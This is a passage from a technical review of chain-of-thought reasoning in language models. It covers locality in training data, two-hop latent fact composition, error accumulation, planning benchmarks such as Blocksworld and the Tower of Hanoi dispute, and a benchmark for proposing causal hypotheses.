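The true probability that C = 1 given A = 1 is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74. Chaining the learned links gives 0.86 × 0.77 + 0.14 × 0.23 ≈ 0.694, and direct prediction gives 0.5. The squared error is about 0.002 for chaining and 0.058 for direct prediction, which is almost 28 times larger. This matches the formula, in which λ is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 and the ratio of the chaining error to the direct error is (1 − 0.81)² ≈ 0.036, or about 1/28.

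The proof also requires the true probabilities to be "doubly stochastic". For two-valued variables, this means P(C = 1 | B = 1) and P(C = 1 | B = 0) must add up to 1, as 0.8 and 0.2 do. Without this condition, a blind guess can happen to be more accurate than chaining. If the two probabilities were 0.45 and 0.95, the true answer would be exactly 0.5, and chaining would give 0.518.

### Testing the theorem on trained networks

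Prystawski and colleagues then trained small transformers on Bayes nets that were much more complex than a chain. Each net had 100 two-valued variables and 100 random arrows. They made the dependencies fairly strong, because otherwise a model could do well by ignoring the evidence and giving each variable's overall frequency. In each net, they picked 25 pairs of variables that were strongly related but not neighbours, and never showed both variables of a pair in the same training sample. They kept the ten nets with the strongest relationships between these held-out pairs and trained a separate model on a million samples from each.

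Each sample listed some of the variables with their values, in random order. In the local condition, it listed a central variable and those within a few arrows of it, with a fifth of them dropped at random. In a "wrong local" condition, the values came from one net and the neighbourhoods from another, so variables that appeared together were often only weakly related. In a third condition, each sample listed nearly all the variables.

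When the model had trained on the right neighbourhoods, scaffolded and free generation had significantly lower mean squared error on the held-out pairs than direct prediction. In the other conditions, reasoning steps didn't help substantially. The next table shows the results of direct prediction on strongly related pairs that did appear together in training, alongside how often free generation wrote a d-separating set of variables.

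| Training samples | Mean squared error of direct prediction, pairs seen together | Free chains that d-separate | Do steps help with unseen pairs? |
|---|---|---|---|
| right neighbourhoods | 0.003–0.004 | 70% | yes |
| wrong neighbourhoods | 0.052–0.056 | 34% | no |
| nearly all variables | 0.013 | 69% | hardly |

When trained on the right neighbourhoods, the model predicted pairs of variables it had seen together almost perfectly without intermediate steps, and needed steps only to connect variables in different neighbourhoods. A model trained on the wrong neighbourhoods hadn't learned reliable links that it could chain together.

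Another control tested whether extra computation alone explains the gains. The model wrote values for irrelevant variables, as many as the scaffold contained. This gave it just as many extra passes, but its predictions were about as poor as direct ones. In this task at least, the steps had to involve relevant variables. Free generation was practically as accurate as scaffolded generation even though 30% of its chains left some path of influence open, so the steps did not have to be complete.

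Local training also needed less data. A locally trained model using free generation needed about 200 million tokens of training to match the direct predictions of a model trained on about 650 million tokens, which saw nearly all the variables at once and had no pairs held out.

### Facts from separate documents

The theorem makes direct prediction look hopeless partly because it treats each pair of variables separately, so what *q* learns about A with B, or about B with C, cannot affect its direct estimate for A with C. A real network uses the same weights for every pair, so it might link A to C through B within a single forward pass, without writing B down.

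Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, tested this with invented facts, for example that Russ is married to Hay and that Hay was born in a city called Showing. The two-hop question is then "Where was Russ's spouse born?", and Hay is the "bridge entity" between the two facts. They fine-tuned four language models (gave finished models some further training) on 693 pairs of facts, with each fact in its own document and in 30 different wordings. For 450 of the pairs, the training data also included the two-hop question, answered both with and without written steps, to teach the models to combine facts.

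On the other 243 pairs, the models knew the single facts and did well on the two-hop questions when they could write out the steps. Without writing them out, all four models, including GPT-4o, scored at chance.

The locality account predicts this, since Russ and Showing never appeared together. When the experimenters put both facts in the same training document, or in the prompt, Llama 3 8B could answer some of the questions without writing out steps. Balesni and colleagues suggest that shared documents let a model learn a direct link from Russ to Showing. Russ and Showing would then be like the pairs of variables that Prystawski and colleagues' models had seen together.

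Another of their experiments fits less well. They trained Llama 3 8B on only the first fact, for example that a fictional Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favourite programming language is Scala. The facts about Scala came from the model's earlier training. When it had to give the language's creator or release year without writing out steps, it was right roughly 20% of the time. Its training data can't have included the fictional person together with the answer, so it must have combined the two facts without writing them out.

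Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, controlled the training data from the start by inventing 100,000 people, each with one friend, one enemy and attributes such as a birthday and a home town. They trained small models on everyone's biography, but only some of the people also appeared in two-hop statements, such as one giving the birthday of someone's friend. For those people, accuracy on two-hop questions answered without written steps reached 76% in the best training mix. For people who appeared only in plain biographies, it stayed at 1–2% in every mix, even when the model answered 97% of single-fact questions about them correctly. Training text that always named the friend did not help on its own. Karmim and colleagues conclude that the models had learned associations about particular people rather than a general way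 of combining facts, which is close to what we would expect from the locality account. They did not test written steps, and their largest model had only 774 million parameters.

### Why the second lookup fails

Balesni and colleagues tested whether the model failed because the facts were stored in the wrong order. If Hay's birthplace is stored in earlier layers than Russ's marriage, the model retrieves "Hay" too late to look up the city. But if facts were scattered at random, the order would be right about half the time, and accuracy was far below 50%. Training the first facts into lower layers and the second into higher ones did not help either. The researchers suspect that a model learns one representation of Hay for giving her name as an answer but needs another for looking up facts about her. Writing the name would convert the first into the second, because the name then comes in as ordinary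 input.

Work on small models supports this. In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained eight-layer transformers on symbolic facts. The models could combine two facts without writing out the intermediate step only if the second fact had already served as the second step in other two-hop examples. If the second fact had appeared only on its own, the lower layers still found the bridge entity that links the two facts, but the upper layers had only learned to output an answer that was already computed. Running the hidden states through the same layers a second time largely solved the problem.

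Shi (2026), in *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, found a similar mismatch in models of 7 and 8 billion parameters. A model that has just learned that a woman is now a citizen of Japan can state this fact, but when asked for her country's head of state, it often names the leader of her old country. Shi took the original model's hidden state from reading "Japan" and patched it into the middle layers at the words for her country. On a fill-in-the-blank version of the test, this raised accuracy from 21–28% to 54–55% for versions of Qwen2.5-7B that had learned the fact in various ways. Shi then added a training term that makes the model represent a new fact in this form. With this term, accuracy without written steps was 71%, compared with 30% after ordinary fine-tuning and 54% on similar questions about facts the model already knew.

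The new training included no two-hop questions, so the model never saw the woman together with the right head of state. This explains why a model can't simply remember the answer, but not why it has to write the bridge down. The form of its hidden states seems to matter more for that.

Stronger models do more of this without writing out the steps. Testing them on real facts is hard partly because they may have seen the answer next to the question's subject in training. *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, by Yang, Kassner and colleagues, gives the example of asking which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model might answer the United States only because her name often appears near it, so the paper leaves out questions whose subject and answer may have appeared together in training.

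The LessWrong post *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning* uses unusual combinations of facts to make such shortcuts unlikely, for example asking which element's atomic number is the age at which Tesla died. With filler tokens, which raised both figures, Google's Gemini 3 Pro got 60% of two-hop questions and 34% of three-hop questions right. GPT-4 got 9.7% and 3.9%. No model did much better than chance with four hops.

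Accuracy depends heavily on whether the facts are in the prompt or must be recalled. *ImplicitHop* (2026) tested three large open models with reasoning turned off. They combined up to three facts from the prompt with at least 94% accuracy, but when they had to recall the facts, accuracy fell to 37–64% for two hops and at most 12% for four or more. Smaller models are often wrong even with the facts in the prompt. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) reports that transformers with 8 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens, were right about half the time on a two-hop question about three people's birth years, compared with a third of the time for guessing.

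### How chains go wrong

The theorem is about averages over many chains, but a person who asks a model a question usually gets one. In the A, B, C example, the average estimate is 0.694, but a single chain either writes B = 1, with probability 0.86, and estimates 0.77, or writes B = 0 and estimates 0.23. The expected squared error of one chain is about 0.037, not much better than the blind guess's 0.058. Averaging ten chains reduces it to about 0.006. In Prystawski and colleagues' experiment, reasoning through intermediate steps did worse than direct prediction with one or two chains and better with more than three.

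Longer chains also lose information. If each link is 90% truth, the chained estimate is 81% truth after two links, 35% after ten and 12% after twenty. In the theorem's setting, this does limited damage because the estimate only drifts back towards the blind guess.

*On the Cost and Benefit of Chain of Thought* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) splits the error of a chain into two parts. The first is the error the model would still make on the last question if all the earlier steps were right. This part can be small even for unfamiliar problems. For example, a model that has seen only single-digit products, multiplication by ten and addition can work out 7 × 26 by finding 7 × 2 = 14, 10 × 14 = 140, 7 × 6 = 42 and 140 + 42 = 182. The second part comes from mistakes that lead the model to the wrong later questions. It stays bounded, grows in proportion to the number of steps or grows exponentially,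 depending on how much each step amplifies earlier errors. Without some guarantee of stability, it can be arbitrarily large even for a model that is nearly right on every individual question.

In tests on real questions, *Omanic* (2026) found that written steps reduce errors at every hop, but errors still become more common towards the end of the chain. Steps also don't make up for facts the model lacks.

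A model that relies on its latest step is especially vulnerable to an error in that step. Nadgir, Balasubramanian and Chaudhari (2026), in *The Dichotomy Between Pattern Recognition and Step-by-Step Reasoning*, fine-tuned a small model to solve equations by writing operations such as "subtract 10 from both sides". One version also wrote out the new equation after each operation. Like B in the chain, that equation contains everything the later steps need. This version got 97.3% of the answers right. A version that wrote only the operations got 58.7%, hardly more than the 56.4% of a model that wrote no steps.

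The experimenters then replaced some operations with random ones that left the solution unchanged. When each operation had a 30% chance of being replaced, the version that wrote out equations got 190 answers right, while the version that wrote only operations got 428. The equation-writing version also tended to carry its own mistakes forward, and when the experimenters inserted an equation from a different problem, it usually went on to solve that problem. The operations-only version was more robust because its answers depended less on its steps. Even when the experimenters changed nothing, 16.6% of its right answers followed incorrect steps.

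If an intermediate result carries everything the model needs, the order of the steps that led to it should matter little once it is written down. Wang and Wei (2026), in *What Does Chain-of-Thought Contribute at Probe Time?*, gave models finished chains for 1,500 exam questions and asked only for the answer. Accuracy was 49.9% without the chain, 84.2% with it and 83.5% with its sentences shuffled. It was still 78.3% when they cut the chain into three-word pieces and shuffled those, which is hard to explain if the model was following an inference. Wang and Wei think much of the benefit comes from words and short phrases that call up the right associations. Their test doesn't show that order is unimportant while a model is still writing the chain.

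How far these results carry over to reasoning models is uncertain. Prystawski and colleagues' models learned only to predict the next token, and their "worlds" were lists of zeros and ones, with no abstract principles to reason from. A model trained by reinforcement learning can also check a step, abandon it and try another. Many of its steps, such as those in algebra, apply a rule instead of recalling which things occur together.

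Some evidence suggests that such models also work locally, with each step depending mostly on recent text. Nadgir and colleagues let two open reasoning models, Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B, see only the question and the most recent text, up to about a tenth of the length of a typical chain. Both kept roughly 90% of their accuracy on grade-school mathematics and 80% on harder problems. On graduate-level science questions, the larger model kept 80% and the smaller one 65%. These results concern locality within a chain, whereas the original account concerns locality in the training data. Testing that account on a commercial model would require knowing which facts appeared together in its training data, which the developers don't disclose.

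## Breaking a goal into steps and searching for a plan

The cup puzzle lists the swaps for the model to follow, but a planning problem gives only the starting position and the goal, and the model has to find the moves. Several moves are usually possible at each point, and some of them don't lead to the goal. A chain of thought could help by recording the goal, the current position and the moves already tried.

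### States, actions and landmarks

A state is the set of facts true at a given moment, for example that block A is on the table and that nothing is on block B. An action has preconditions, which must be true before the action can happen, and effects, which are the facts it makes true or false. The goal is a set of facts that must be true at the end. A plan is a sequence of actions that leads from the initial state to one in which the goal facts are true.

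Verma, La and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching LLMs to Plan*, write the state that follows when someone carries out action *a* in state *s* as

$$s' = (s \setminus \mathrm{del}(a)) \cup \mathrm{add}(a)$$

where del(*a*) contains the facts that the action makes false and add(*a*) the facts it makes true. Because the rules are exact, a program can check any plan by carrying out its actions one at a time, however the model arrived at them.

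The standard test problem is Blocksworld, in which a block can move only if nothing is on it, and only to the table or onto another block with nothing on it. Suppose that C sits on A, B stands beside them on the table, and the goal is to have A on B and B on C. A chain of thought might run like this:

| Written line | What it does |
|---|---|
| "I want A on B." | names a subgoal |
| "A can't move yet, because C is on it." | checks a precondition |
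| "Move C to the table. Now all three blocks are on the table." | chooses an action and updates the state |
| "Move A onto B. Now A is on B, and C is on the table." | chooses an action and updates the state |
| "B has to go onto C, but it can't move with A on it." | checks a precondition |
| "So A went too early. Go back to three blocks on the table." | abandons the attempt and restores an earlier state |
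| "Put B on C first." | names a new subgoal |
| "Move B onto C, then A onto B. Now A is on B and B is on C." | updates the state and reaches the goal |

The finished plan has three moves: C to the table, B onto C, A onto B. The failed attempt doesn't appear in it, although it may be why B moves before A. Every move in Blocksworld can be undone, so the attempt was a detour rather than a dead end. In Sokoban, the player can push boxes but not pull them, so a box stuck in a corner is a dead end.

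A landmark is a condition that must be true at some point in every successful plan. Here "nothing is on A" is a landmark, because A has to move and starts with C on top of it. The model can check a precondition by looking at one state, but proving that something is a landmark means showing that no plan can avoid it, which involves many states. Reachability questions, such as whether a fact can ever become true, also involve many states. Three blocks can be arranged in 13 ways, five in 501, and ten in almost 59 million.

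### From worked examples to reasoning models

Early methods prompted a model to split a problem into smaller ones and solve them in order. Tree of Thoughts, introduced in 2023, added search. The model proposes several next steps, a scoring rule picks the most promising, and the program can return to an earlier point. *Tree of Thoughts as a Classical Heuristic Search Problem* (2026) works through a Blocksworld example. Each node of the tree holds the problem description and the actions so far, both in ordinary words, along with the cost so far and an estimate of the remaining cost. An outside simulator checks whether the plan reaches the goal. The written steps affect the result because the program uses them to decide where to search next. But the program also does much of the searching, so its success is weak evidence about what an ordinary chain of thought does.

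In *Chain of Thoughtlessness?*, Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024) tested whether worked examples could teach a model a procedure that it would then apply to larger problems. In the simplest version, every block started on the table and the goal was a single stack in a given order. The examples showed stacks of two or three blocks, while the test problems had up to twenty. GPT-4 solved 3.8% of 261 such problems without examples and 59.3% with worked solutions to this specific kind of problem. Examples of a general method, which takes every stack apart and rebuilds from the table, gave 51.3%. Telling the model to think step by step gave 5%. With every prompt, accuracy fell steeply as the stacks grew taller than those in the examples, even though the procedure for twenty blocks is the same as for three.

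Small errors that add up could explain such a decline. Stechly and colleagues tested this on arithmetic expressions with many nested brackets. GPT-4-Turbo got all 118 possible single operations right, but its accuracy fell as the expressions grew longer. They conclude that the model had not learned the procedure. That may be too strong, because in a long expression the model also has to find the right operation and copy the rest correctly. The test of single operations didn't cover either skill.

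The first reasoning models did much better. The group's benchmark, PlanBench, includes 600 Blocksworld problems with three to five blocks. In *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?*, Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati (2024) found that the best ordinary language model solved 62.6% of them, while o1-preview, an early version of OpenAI's o1, solved 97.8%. "Mystery" Blocksworld has the same problems with the names of actions and facts disguised. Every ordinary model solved less than 5% of these, while o1-preview solved 52.8%.

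Larger problems were still hard for o1-preview, which solved 23.6% of those whose shortest plan had 20 to 40 steps. Valmeekam and colleagues also gave it 100 problems with impossible goals. It identified 27 as impossible and wrote a complete plan that could not work for 54. Fast Downward, a conventional planning program, solved all the solvable problems in the original set in about a quarter of a second each.

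Two later projects had models write out the kinds of line in the table above. Verma and colleagues trained models on chains that give the state before and after each action, with a validator checking every transition. Accuracy reached up to 94%, a gain of 66 percentage points over the original model. In *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique* (Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues, 2025), Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote a plan, checked each action's preconditions and resulting state, and tried again if it found a fault. Without training or a validator, its accuracy on problems with three to five blocks rose from 49.8% to 89.3%.

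Written checks probably help, but both methods also changed other things. The trained models learned from the validator's corrections, and Gemini had up to ten rounds to revise its plan.

### Two planning abilities

A single planning score doesn't show which part of planning has improved. *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies the parts separately using ACPBench-Hard, a benchmark that covers 13 kinds of planning problem. Its 1,040 items are split evenly among eight subtasks, and a program checks the answers.

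| Subtask | What the model must give | Main source of difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| applicability | every action possible in the current state | tracking actions and states |
| progression | the facts that an action makes true and false | tracking actions and states |
| validation | the first invalid action in a plan | tracking actions and states |
| next action | an action that leads towards the goal | mostly tracking, but weakly |
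| justification | a shorter version of a plan with needless steps | neither |
| reachability | a fact that can never become true | surveying possible states |
| action reachability | an action that can never become possible | surveying possible states |
| landmarks | a fact that every plan must make true on the way | surveying possible states |

The study tested 11 open models from the Qwen, Gemma and Granite families, each with at most 27 billion parameters, in three conditions. In the direct condition, the examples in the prompt showed only answers. In the CoT condition, the examples included worked reasoning, and the model ran in thinking mode, where it writes a long chain of thought before it answers. In the scratchpad condition, the model worked inside a coding agent that could read and write files. The model had to keep records similar to a search program's, with separate files for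 states still to explore, states already visited, dead ends and the reasons for them, and candidate answers.

Huang and colleagues then fitted statistical models from educational testing, which estimate the abilities behind a set of right and wrong answers. With one ability θ and an item of difficulty *b*, the chance of a right answer is σ(θ − *b*), where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + *e*⁻ˣ). The version they prefer has two abilities and multiplies the chances:

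$$P(\text{right}) = \sigma(\theta_1 - b_1)\,\sigma(\theta_2 - b_2)$$

If the first factor is 0.95 and the second is 0.2, the model has a 19% chance of being right, and perfecting the first ability would raise this only to 20%. A version that let strength in one ability make up for weakness in the other fitted much worse. However, the two-ability model correctly predicted 86.1% of held-out results, a modest gain over the 84.7% predicted by a single-ability model.

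The first ability, operational reasoning, is needed to track actions and states. The second, structural enumeration, is needed to judge reachability and landmarks. Compared with answering directly, using a chain of thought raised operational reasoning by 1.81 units and lowered structural enumeration by 0.39. If a model started with a 50% chance of success on each ability for a given item, these changes would move the chances to 86% for operational reasoning and 40% for structural enumeration. Larger models were also much better at operational reasoning but hardly better at structural enumeration.

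The scratchpad files helped less than an ordinary chain of thought. On 800 items, the largest Qwen3.5 model got 47.8% right when it answered directly, 62.0% with a chain of thought and 53.6% with the scratchpad. The scratchpad also did no better than the chain of thought in seven of the eight models that could use the agent properly. On the quarter of items that required the most of the second ability, the Qwen model got 5.5% right with a chain of thought and 1% with the scratchpad. With scores that low, a small improvement would be hard to detect.

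One failure from an earlier run of the agent shows that a model can fail to act on its own written notes. The problem involved parcels, airports and other locations, and the model had to name an action that could never become possible. One correct answer was to unload a plane at a location with no airport. The model instead named a flight between two airports that was immediately possible. It had guessed which locations were airports based on where the plane was, instead of using the list in the problem. It had written a reminder to check whether other locations could be airports, but never did so.

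Part of the difficulty is finding an answer rather than recognising one. With a chain of thought, the models found an action that could never become possible only about 3% of the time, but picked the right one from four options 69% of the time. The gap was almost as large for listing the possible actions in a state, so it isn't specific to identifying actions that can never become possible.

Huang and colleagues also trained a probe to judge from the hidden states of Qwen3.5 models whether a proposed answer was valid. On average, the probe was right 66% of the time, while the models' own judgements were right 50% of the time. On progression, which covers what an action changes, the probe's accuracy was 88%, and in 45% of samples it was right while the model's output was wrong. On landmarks and action reachability, its accuracy was only about 58%.

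This could explain the split. If the hidden states already distinguish right from wrong answers about an action's effects, extra reasoning can use that information, while for landmarks there may be little information to use. But a probe learns from correct labels, so it can combine clues that the model itself never uses to judge a plan.

### The Tower of Hanoi dispute

The Tower of Hanoi has three pegs and *n* disks of different sizes, stacked on the first peg with the largest at the bottom. The player moves one disk at a time, never puts a larger disk on a smaller one, and must get the whole stack to the third peg. This takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so three disks need 7 and ten need 1,023.

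*The Illusion of Thinking*, by Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple (June 2025), tested reasoning models including DeepSeek-R1, o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on this puzzle and three others. Accuracy fell to zero once the problems passed a certain size. Near that point the models also began to write shorter chains, although they had plenty of tokens left. Giving them an explicit algorithm did not help. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had not acquired a general ability to solve such problems.

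Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, blamed the tests. In one of the other puzzles, the player must ferry pairs of people across a river under rules about who may be left with whom. This puzzle has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three, yet the test counted every failure to solve it against the model. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) also criticises the use of unsolvable starting positions. The objection is decisive for those cases, but it doesn't apply to the Tower of Hanoi, which has a solution at every size.

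For that puzzle, Lawsen pointed to output length. A full list of moves takes about ten tokens per move, so a limit of 64,000 tokens leaves room for roughly 12 disks. But most of the models failed before nine disks, so the limit can't be the cause. Lawsen suggests that the models stopped before they had to, and cites an output that describes the pattern and leaves out the remaining moves, with a note that this is to keep the answer short. When Lawsen asked several models for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks, nearly all the answers were right, though there were only a few trials.

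The programs show that the models knew the method, which appears in many textbooks, but not that they could write out every move correctly themselves. Even a small error rate matters over a long answer. If each token is right with probability 0.9999, a list of 10,000 tokens, about enough for ten disks, is fully correct only 37% of the time.

The puzzle is also a poor test of search. A simple rule gives the right move at every point, so the model never has to choose between promising branches. A long solution mostly tests whether the model can keep an accurate record, while a much shorter Blocksworld problem can require more planning.

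Later models have made the original collapse less important. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) found that the small model GPT-5-mini, working alone, solved about 73% of a set of Tower of Hanoi problems of increasing size.

### Long plans and unfamiliar names

A planning problem can be hard for a model because its shortest plan is long or because its names are unfamiliar. Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026), in *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, separated these causes by replacing the names of actions and facts in 40 Blocksworld problems with meaningless ones. The possible moves and shortest plans did not change. Qwen 2.5-72B solved 27 of the problems with the original names and 16 when every name was replaced.

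Debnath and colleagues also looked for a way to predict the length of the shortest plan without finding it. The best predictor was a decades-old estimate from classical planning, calculated as if actions never made any fact false. Its average rank correlation with the true length was 0.93, where 1 would be a perfect ranking. Such an estimate can't predict the effect of renaming, because it depends only on the structure of the problem. The renaming result comes from one older model and few problems, and the prompt asked for only the final list of actions. Renaming might hurt a model less if it writes out its reasoning.

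The strongest models do lose less. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp created 360 new problems of eight kinds for *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (2025, since updated with models from 2026). The problems were much harder than those in PlanBench, with up to 477 blocks and some plans of more than 1,000 steps. Each model had one attempt and no tools, and a program checked every plan. For comparison, they also ran leading conventional planners, including Scorpion Maidu, which won a track of the 2023 International Planning Competition. These planners had up to 30 minutes per problem.

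| System | Solved with ordinary names | Solved with random names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu | 234 | 234 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro solved more problems than the best conventional planner when the names were ordinary, and almost as many when they were random strings. GPT-5 wrote one valid plan of 1,729 steps. The conventional planners did better on some kinds of problem, such as coordinating planetary rovers, and they use a tiny fraction of the computing power. They are also still clearly better at finding the shortest plan. Newer language models have since come out, so these figures probably understate what current systems can do.

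In their chains of thought, Gemini models often put every block on the table and rebuilt from there, a procedure that GPT-4 had failed to extend beyond a few blocks in 2024. Gemini 3.1 Pro also regularly recognised four of the eight kinds of problem despite the random names. For instance, it worked out that a puzzle about pushing objects on a grid was Sokoban. Memory of similar problems may have helped it solve those four kinds. But on the four kinds it never recognised, it solved only seven fewer problems in total with random names than with ordinary ones.

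The older PlanBench problems are now easy for some models. La Malfa and colleagues report that Gemini-3-flash solved about 97% or more of the problems in each of four sets, including Mystery Blocksworld. GPT-5.4 averaged only 28% on the same sets, compared with 77% for GPT-5-mini. A newer and larger model is unlikely to plan so much worse, so settings such as the amount of reasoning may explain part of the gap. The scores are also rough, because another language model graded the answers, and its scores for one set of answers varied by up to 12 points between runs.

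### What better plans say about the text

A comparison between a model that reasons in writing and one that doesn't usually changes several things at once, so these gains don't by themselves show that reasoning models plan well because they use the subgoals and states they write down. In Huang and colleagues' experiment, the CoT condition differed from the direct one in the examples in the prompt, the thinking mode, and an extra turn in which the model extracted its final answer. For the Qwen models, the settings for choosing each token also differed. A longer text also always gives the network more passes in which to compute.

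Comparing one model with its thinking mode on and off removes some of these differences. Goebel and Zips (2025) did this on 93 problems in *Can LLM-Reasoning Models Replace Classical Planning?* Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 63.4% with thinking and 58.1% without, a difference of five problems. Gemini 2 Flash solved 35.5% in its thinking version and 23.7% in its ordinary one. In both cases, however, the prompt asked the model to outline its approach and then list its actions with a reason for each, so the comparison measures what a long chain adds to a short explanation. If the model followed the order in the prompt, it named each action before giving the reason, so that reason could affect only later actions.

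A direct answer to a planning problem is not a clean test of planning without text, because even a bare plan contains written steps. Once the model writes "move C to the table", that action becomes part of the input for everything that follows. But a bare plan leaves out the state that results from each action and any record of failed attempts. It resembles the version of Nadgir and colleagues' equation solver that wrote its operations but not the new equations. That version did hardly better than one that wrote no steps.

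Shojaee and colleagues tried to control for the amount of computation by giving thinking and non-thinking models the same total number of tokens, so the non-thinking models could make many short attempts in place of one long one. The non-thinking models did as well or better on easy puzzles, the thinking models did better on puzzles of medium difficulty, and both failed on the hardest. The medium-difficulty result shows that the number of tokens alone doesn't explain the benefit of thinking. The meaning of the text may not explain it either, because one long chain also allows more successive steps than many short ones, and reinforcement learning may have improved the network in ways that don't depend on the text.

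The length of the chains is also hard to interpret. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote many more reasoning tokens when Corrêa and colleagues replaced the names with random strings, sometimes reaching its limit of 65,536. It may have needed the words to keep track of unfamiliar objects, or it may have needed the extra forward passes that came with writing more tokens. Models can also plan a short way ahead in their hidden states, for example by choosing a rhyme before writing the line that leads to it, and some learn to plan from search records whose content is wrong.

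Another experiment by Huang and colleagues gives better evidence that content matters. They used a conventional planner to work out lists of reachable facts, added these to the prompt, and asked the large Qwen model the reachability questions. A complete list raised its accuracy from 55.4% to 70.0%, but a partial list lowered it to 36.9%, apparently because the model assumed that missing facts were unreachable. A false list that supported a wrong answer lowered accuracy by about 23 points, while irrelevant text of the same length made no clear difference. A 12-billion-parameter Gemma model showed the same pattern.

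The model could not reliably produce such a list. When it had to write a program to work out the reachable states, it answered only 35.4% of the reachability questions correctly, mostly because the program misdescribed the problem. Across all eight subtasks, the final answer was correct whenever the program's list was.

So these models do use a written list of the possible states when they have one. But the researchers put those lists in the prompt, where it makes sense for a model to treat them as facts. A model might rely less on a sentence it wrote itself, since it can often work out the same thing again from the question. Researchers could test this by altering a line the model wrote, as was done with Kang and colleagues' sums. If they changed "all three blocks are on the table" to "C is on B", a model that relies on its own text would first move C off B.

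## Proposing causal hypotheses and choosing experiments

In Blocksworld, the problem states what every action does, and the model has to find actions that lead to the goal. Scientists and investigators often work in the other direction, from what happened to what caused it. This is harder than predicting a variable in a known network, because the links between variables are unknown. Several explanations may fit the evidence equally well, so a good answer can be a set of hypotheses and an experiment that would distinguish them.

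### Four operations

Suppose a website has become slow. Finding the cause involves four operations, and a written list could help with each in a different way.

| Operation | Example | What writing could add |
|---|---|---|
| list candidate causes | a memory leak, a slow database, a surge of visitors | earlier items stay in the input, so the model can avoid repeating them and look for kinds of cause it has missed |
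| derive what each cause predicts | a leak gets worse until someone restarts the server, while a surge shows up in the traffic logs | each prediction gets its own forward passes, and a long derivation can build on intermediate results |
| discard causes that conflict with the data | traffic was normal, so there was no surge | the model can compare a written prediction with the observation, and a note of the rejection can stop it from returning to the idea |
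| choose the next observation | restart the server and see whether the speed recovers | the model can compare the predictions of all the remaining causes |

Listing hypotheses can also do harm. After writing "memory leak", a model may list three variants of the same idea. Or it may already favour one cause and add the others only because such lists usually have several items.

### Five graphs that fit one observation

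A causal graph has an arrow from each cause to its direct effects. It is acyclic if following the arrows never leads back to the starting point. A node's descendants are all the nodes its arrows lead to, directly or through other nodes. We assume that disturbing a node changes only its descendants.

Three nodes, A, B and C, allow 25 acyclic graphs. An experimenter disturbs A, and both B and C change. No arrow can now point to A, because B and C are both downstream of it and such an arrow would complete a loop. If there is no arrow between B and C, A must point to both. If B causes C, A must point to B and may or may not also point to C. The same holds with B and C exchanged, so five graphs remain:

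| Graph | Disturbing B changes | Disturbing C changes | Does C change if we disturb A but hold B fixed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A causes B, and A separately causes C | nothing | nothing | yes |
| A causes B, and B causes C | C | nothing | no |
| A causes B, B causes C, and A also causes C directly | C | nothing | yes |
| A causes C, and C causes B | nothing | B | yes |
| A causes C, C causes B, and A also causes B directly | nothing | B | yes |

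Disturbing B is a good next experiment. If C changes, only the second and third graphs remain possible, and if nothing changes, the other three do.

If C changes, disturbing C would now be useless, because both remaining graphs predict that nothing will happen. No experiment that disturbs a single node can distinguish the two graphs, since every node has the same descendants in both. The experimenter has to disturb A while holding B fixed and see whether C still changes.

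That experiment would have been a poor choice at the start, when four of the five graphs predicted the same result. The best experiment depends on which hypotheses are left, so a model that has lost track of them can't choose well.

### How many of the admissible graphs models find

Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *HypoSpace*, turned problems like this one into a benchmark. In each problem, a program works out the admissible set, which contains every hypothesis consistent with the observations. The model then makes *N* proposals, usually as many as there are admissible hypotheses. If 𝓗 stands for the admissible set and |𝓗| for its size, the three measures are

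$$\text{validity} = \frac{\text{proposals that fit the observations}}{N}$$

$$\text{uniqueness} = \frac{\text{proposals that differ from all earlier ones}}{N}$$

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\text{proposals that fit and differ from all earlier ones}}{|\mathcal{H}|}$$

Suppose a model makes five proposals for the example above. Three are different admissible graphs, one repeats an earlier graph, and one has B causing A, which the first observation rules out. Validity and uniqueness are both 80%, but recovery is 60%.

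The table below gives the results for causal graphs with six nodes. The last column gives the average number of tokens each model used per run across all the benchmark's tasks.

| Model | Validity | Uniqueness | Recovery | Tokens per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4 | 100% | 99.8% | 99.8% | 2.5 million |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 99.2% | 99.2% | 1.3 million |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.8% | 99.4% | 99.2% | 1.9 million |
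| DeepSeek-R1 | 98.2% | 81.2% | 79.5% | 2.5 million |
| Claude Opus 4 | 59.3% | 90.0% | 51.1% | 0.4 million |
| GPT-4o | 72.8% | 22.9% | 6.7% | 0.3 million |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10.4% | 38.0% | 2.3% | 0.3 million |

The models failed in different ways. DeepSeek-R1's graphs nearly always fitted the observations, but about a fifth of them repeated earlier ones. Claude Opus 4 seldom repeated itself, but four in ten of its graphs conflicted with the observations. Most of GPT-4o's graphs were valid, but it kept proposing the same few, and 93% of the valid ones had three arrows or fewer.

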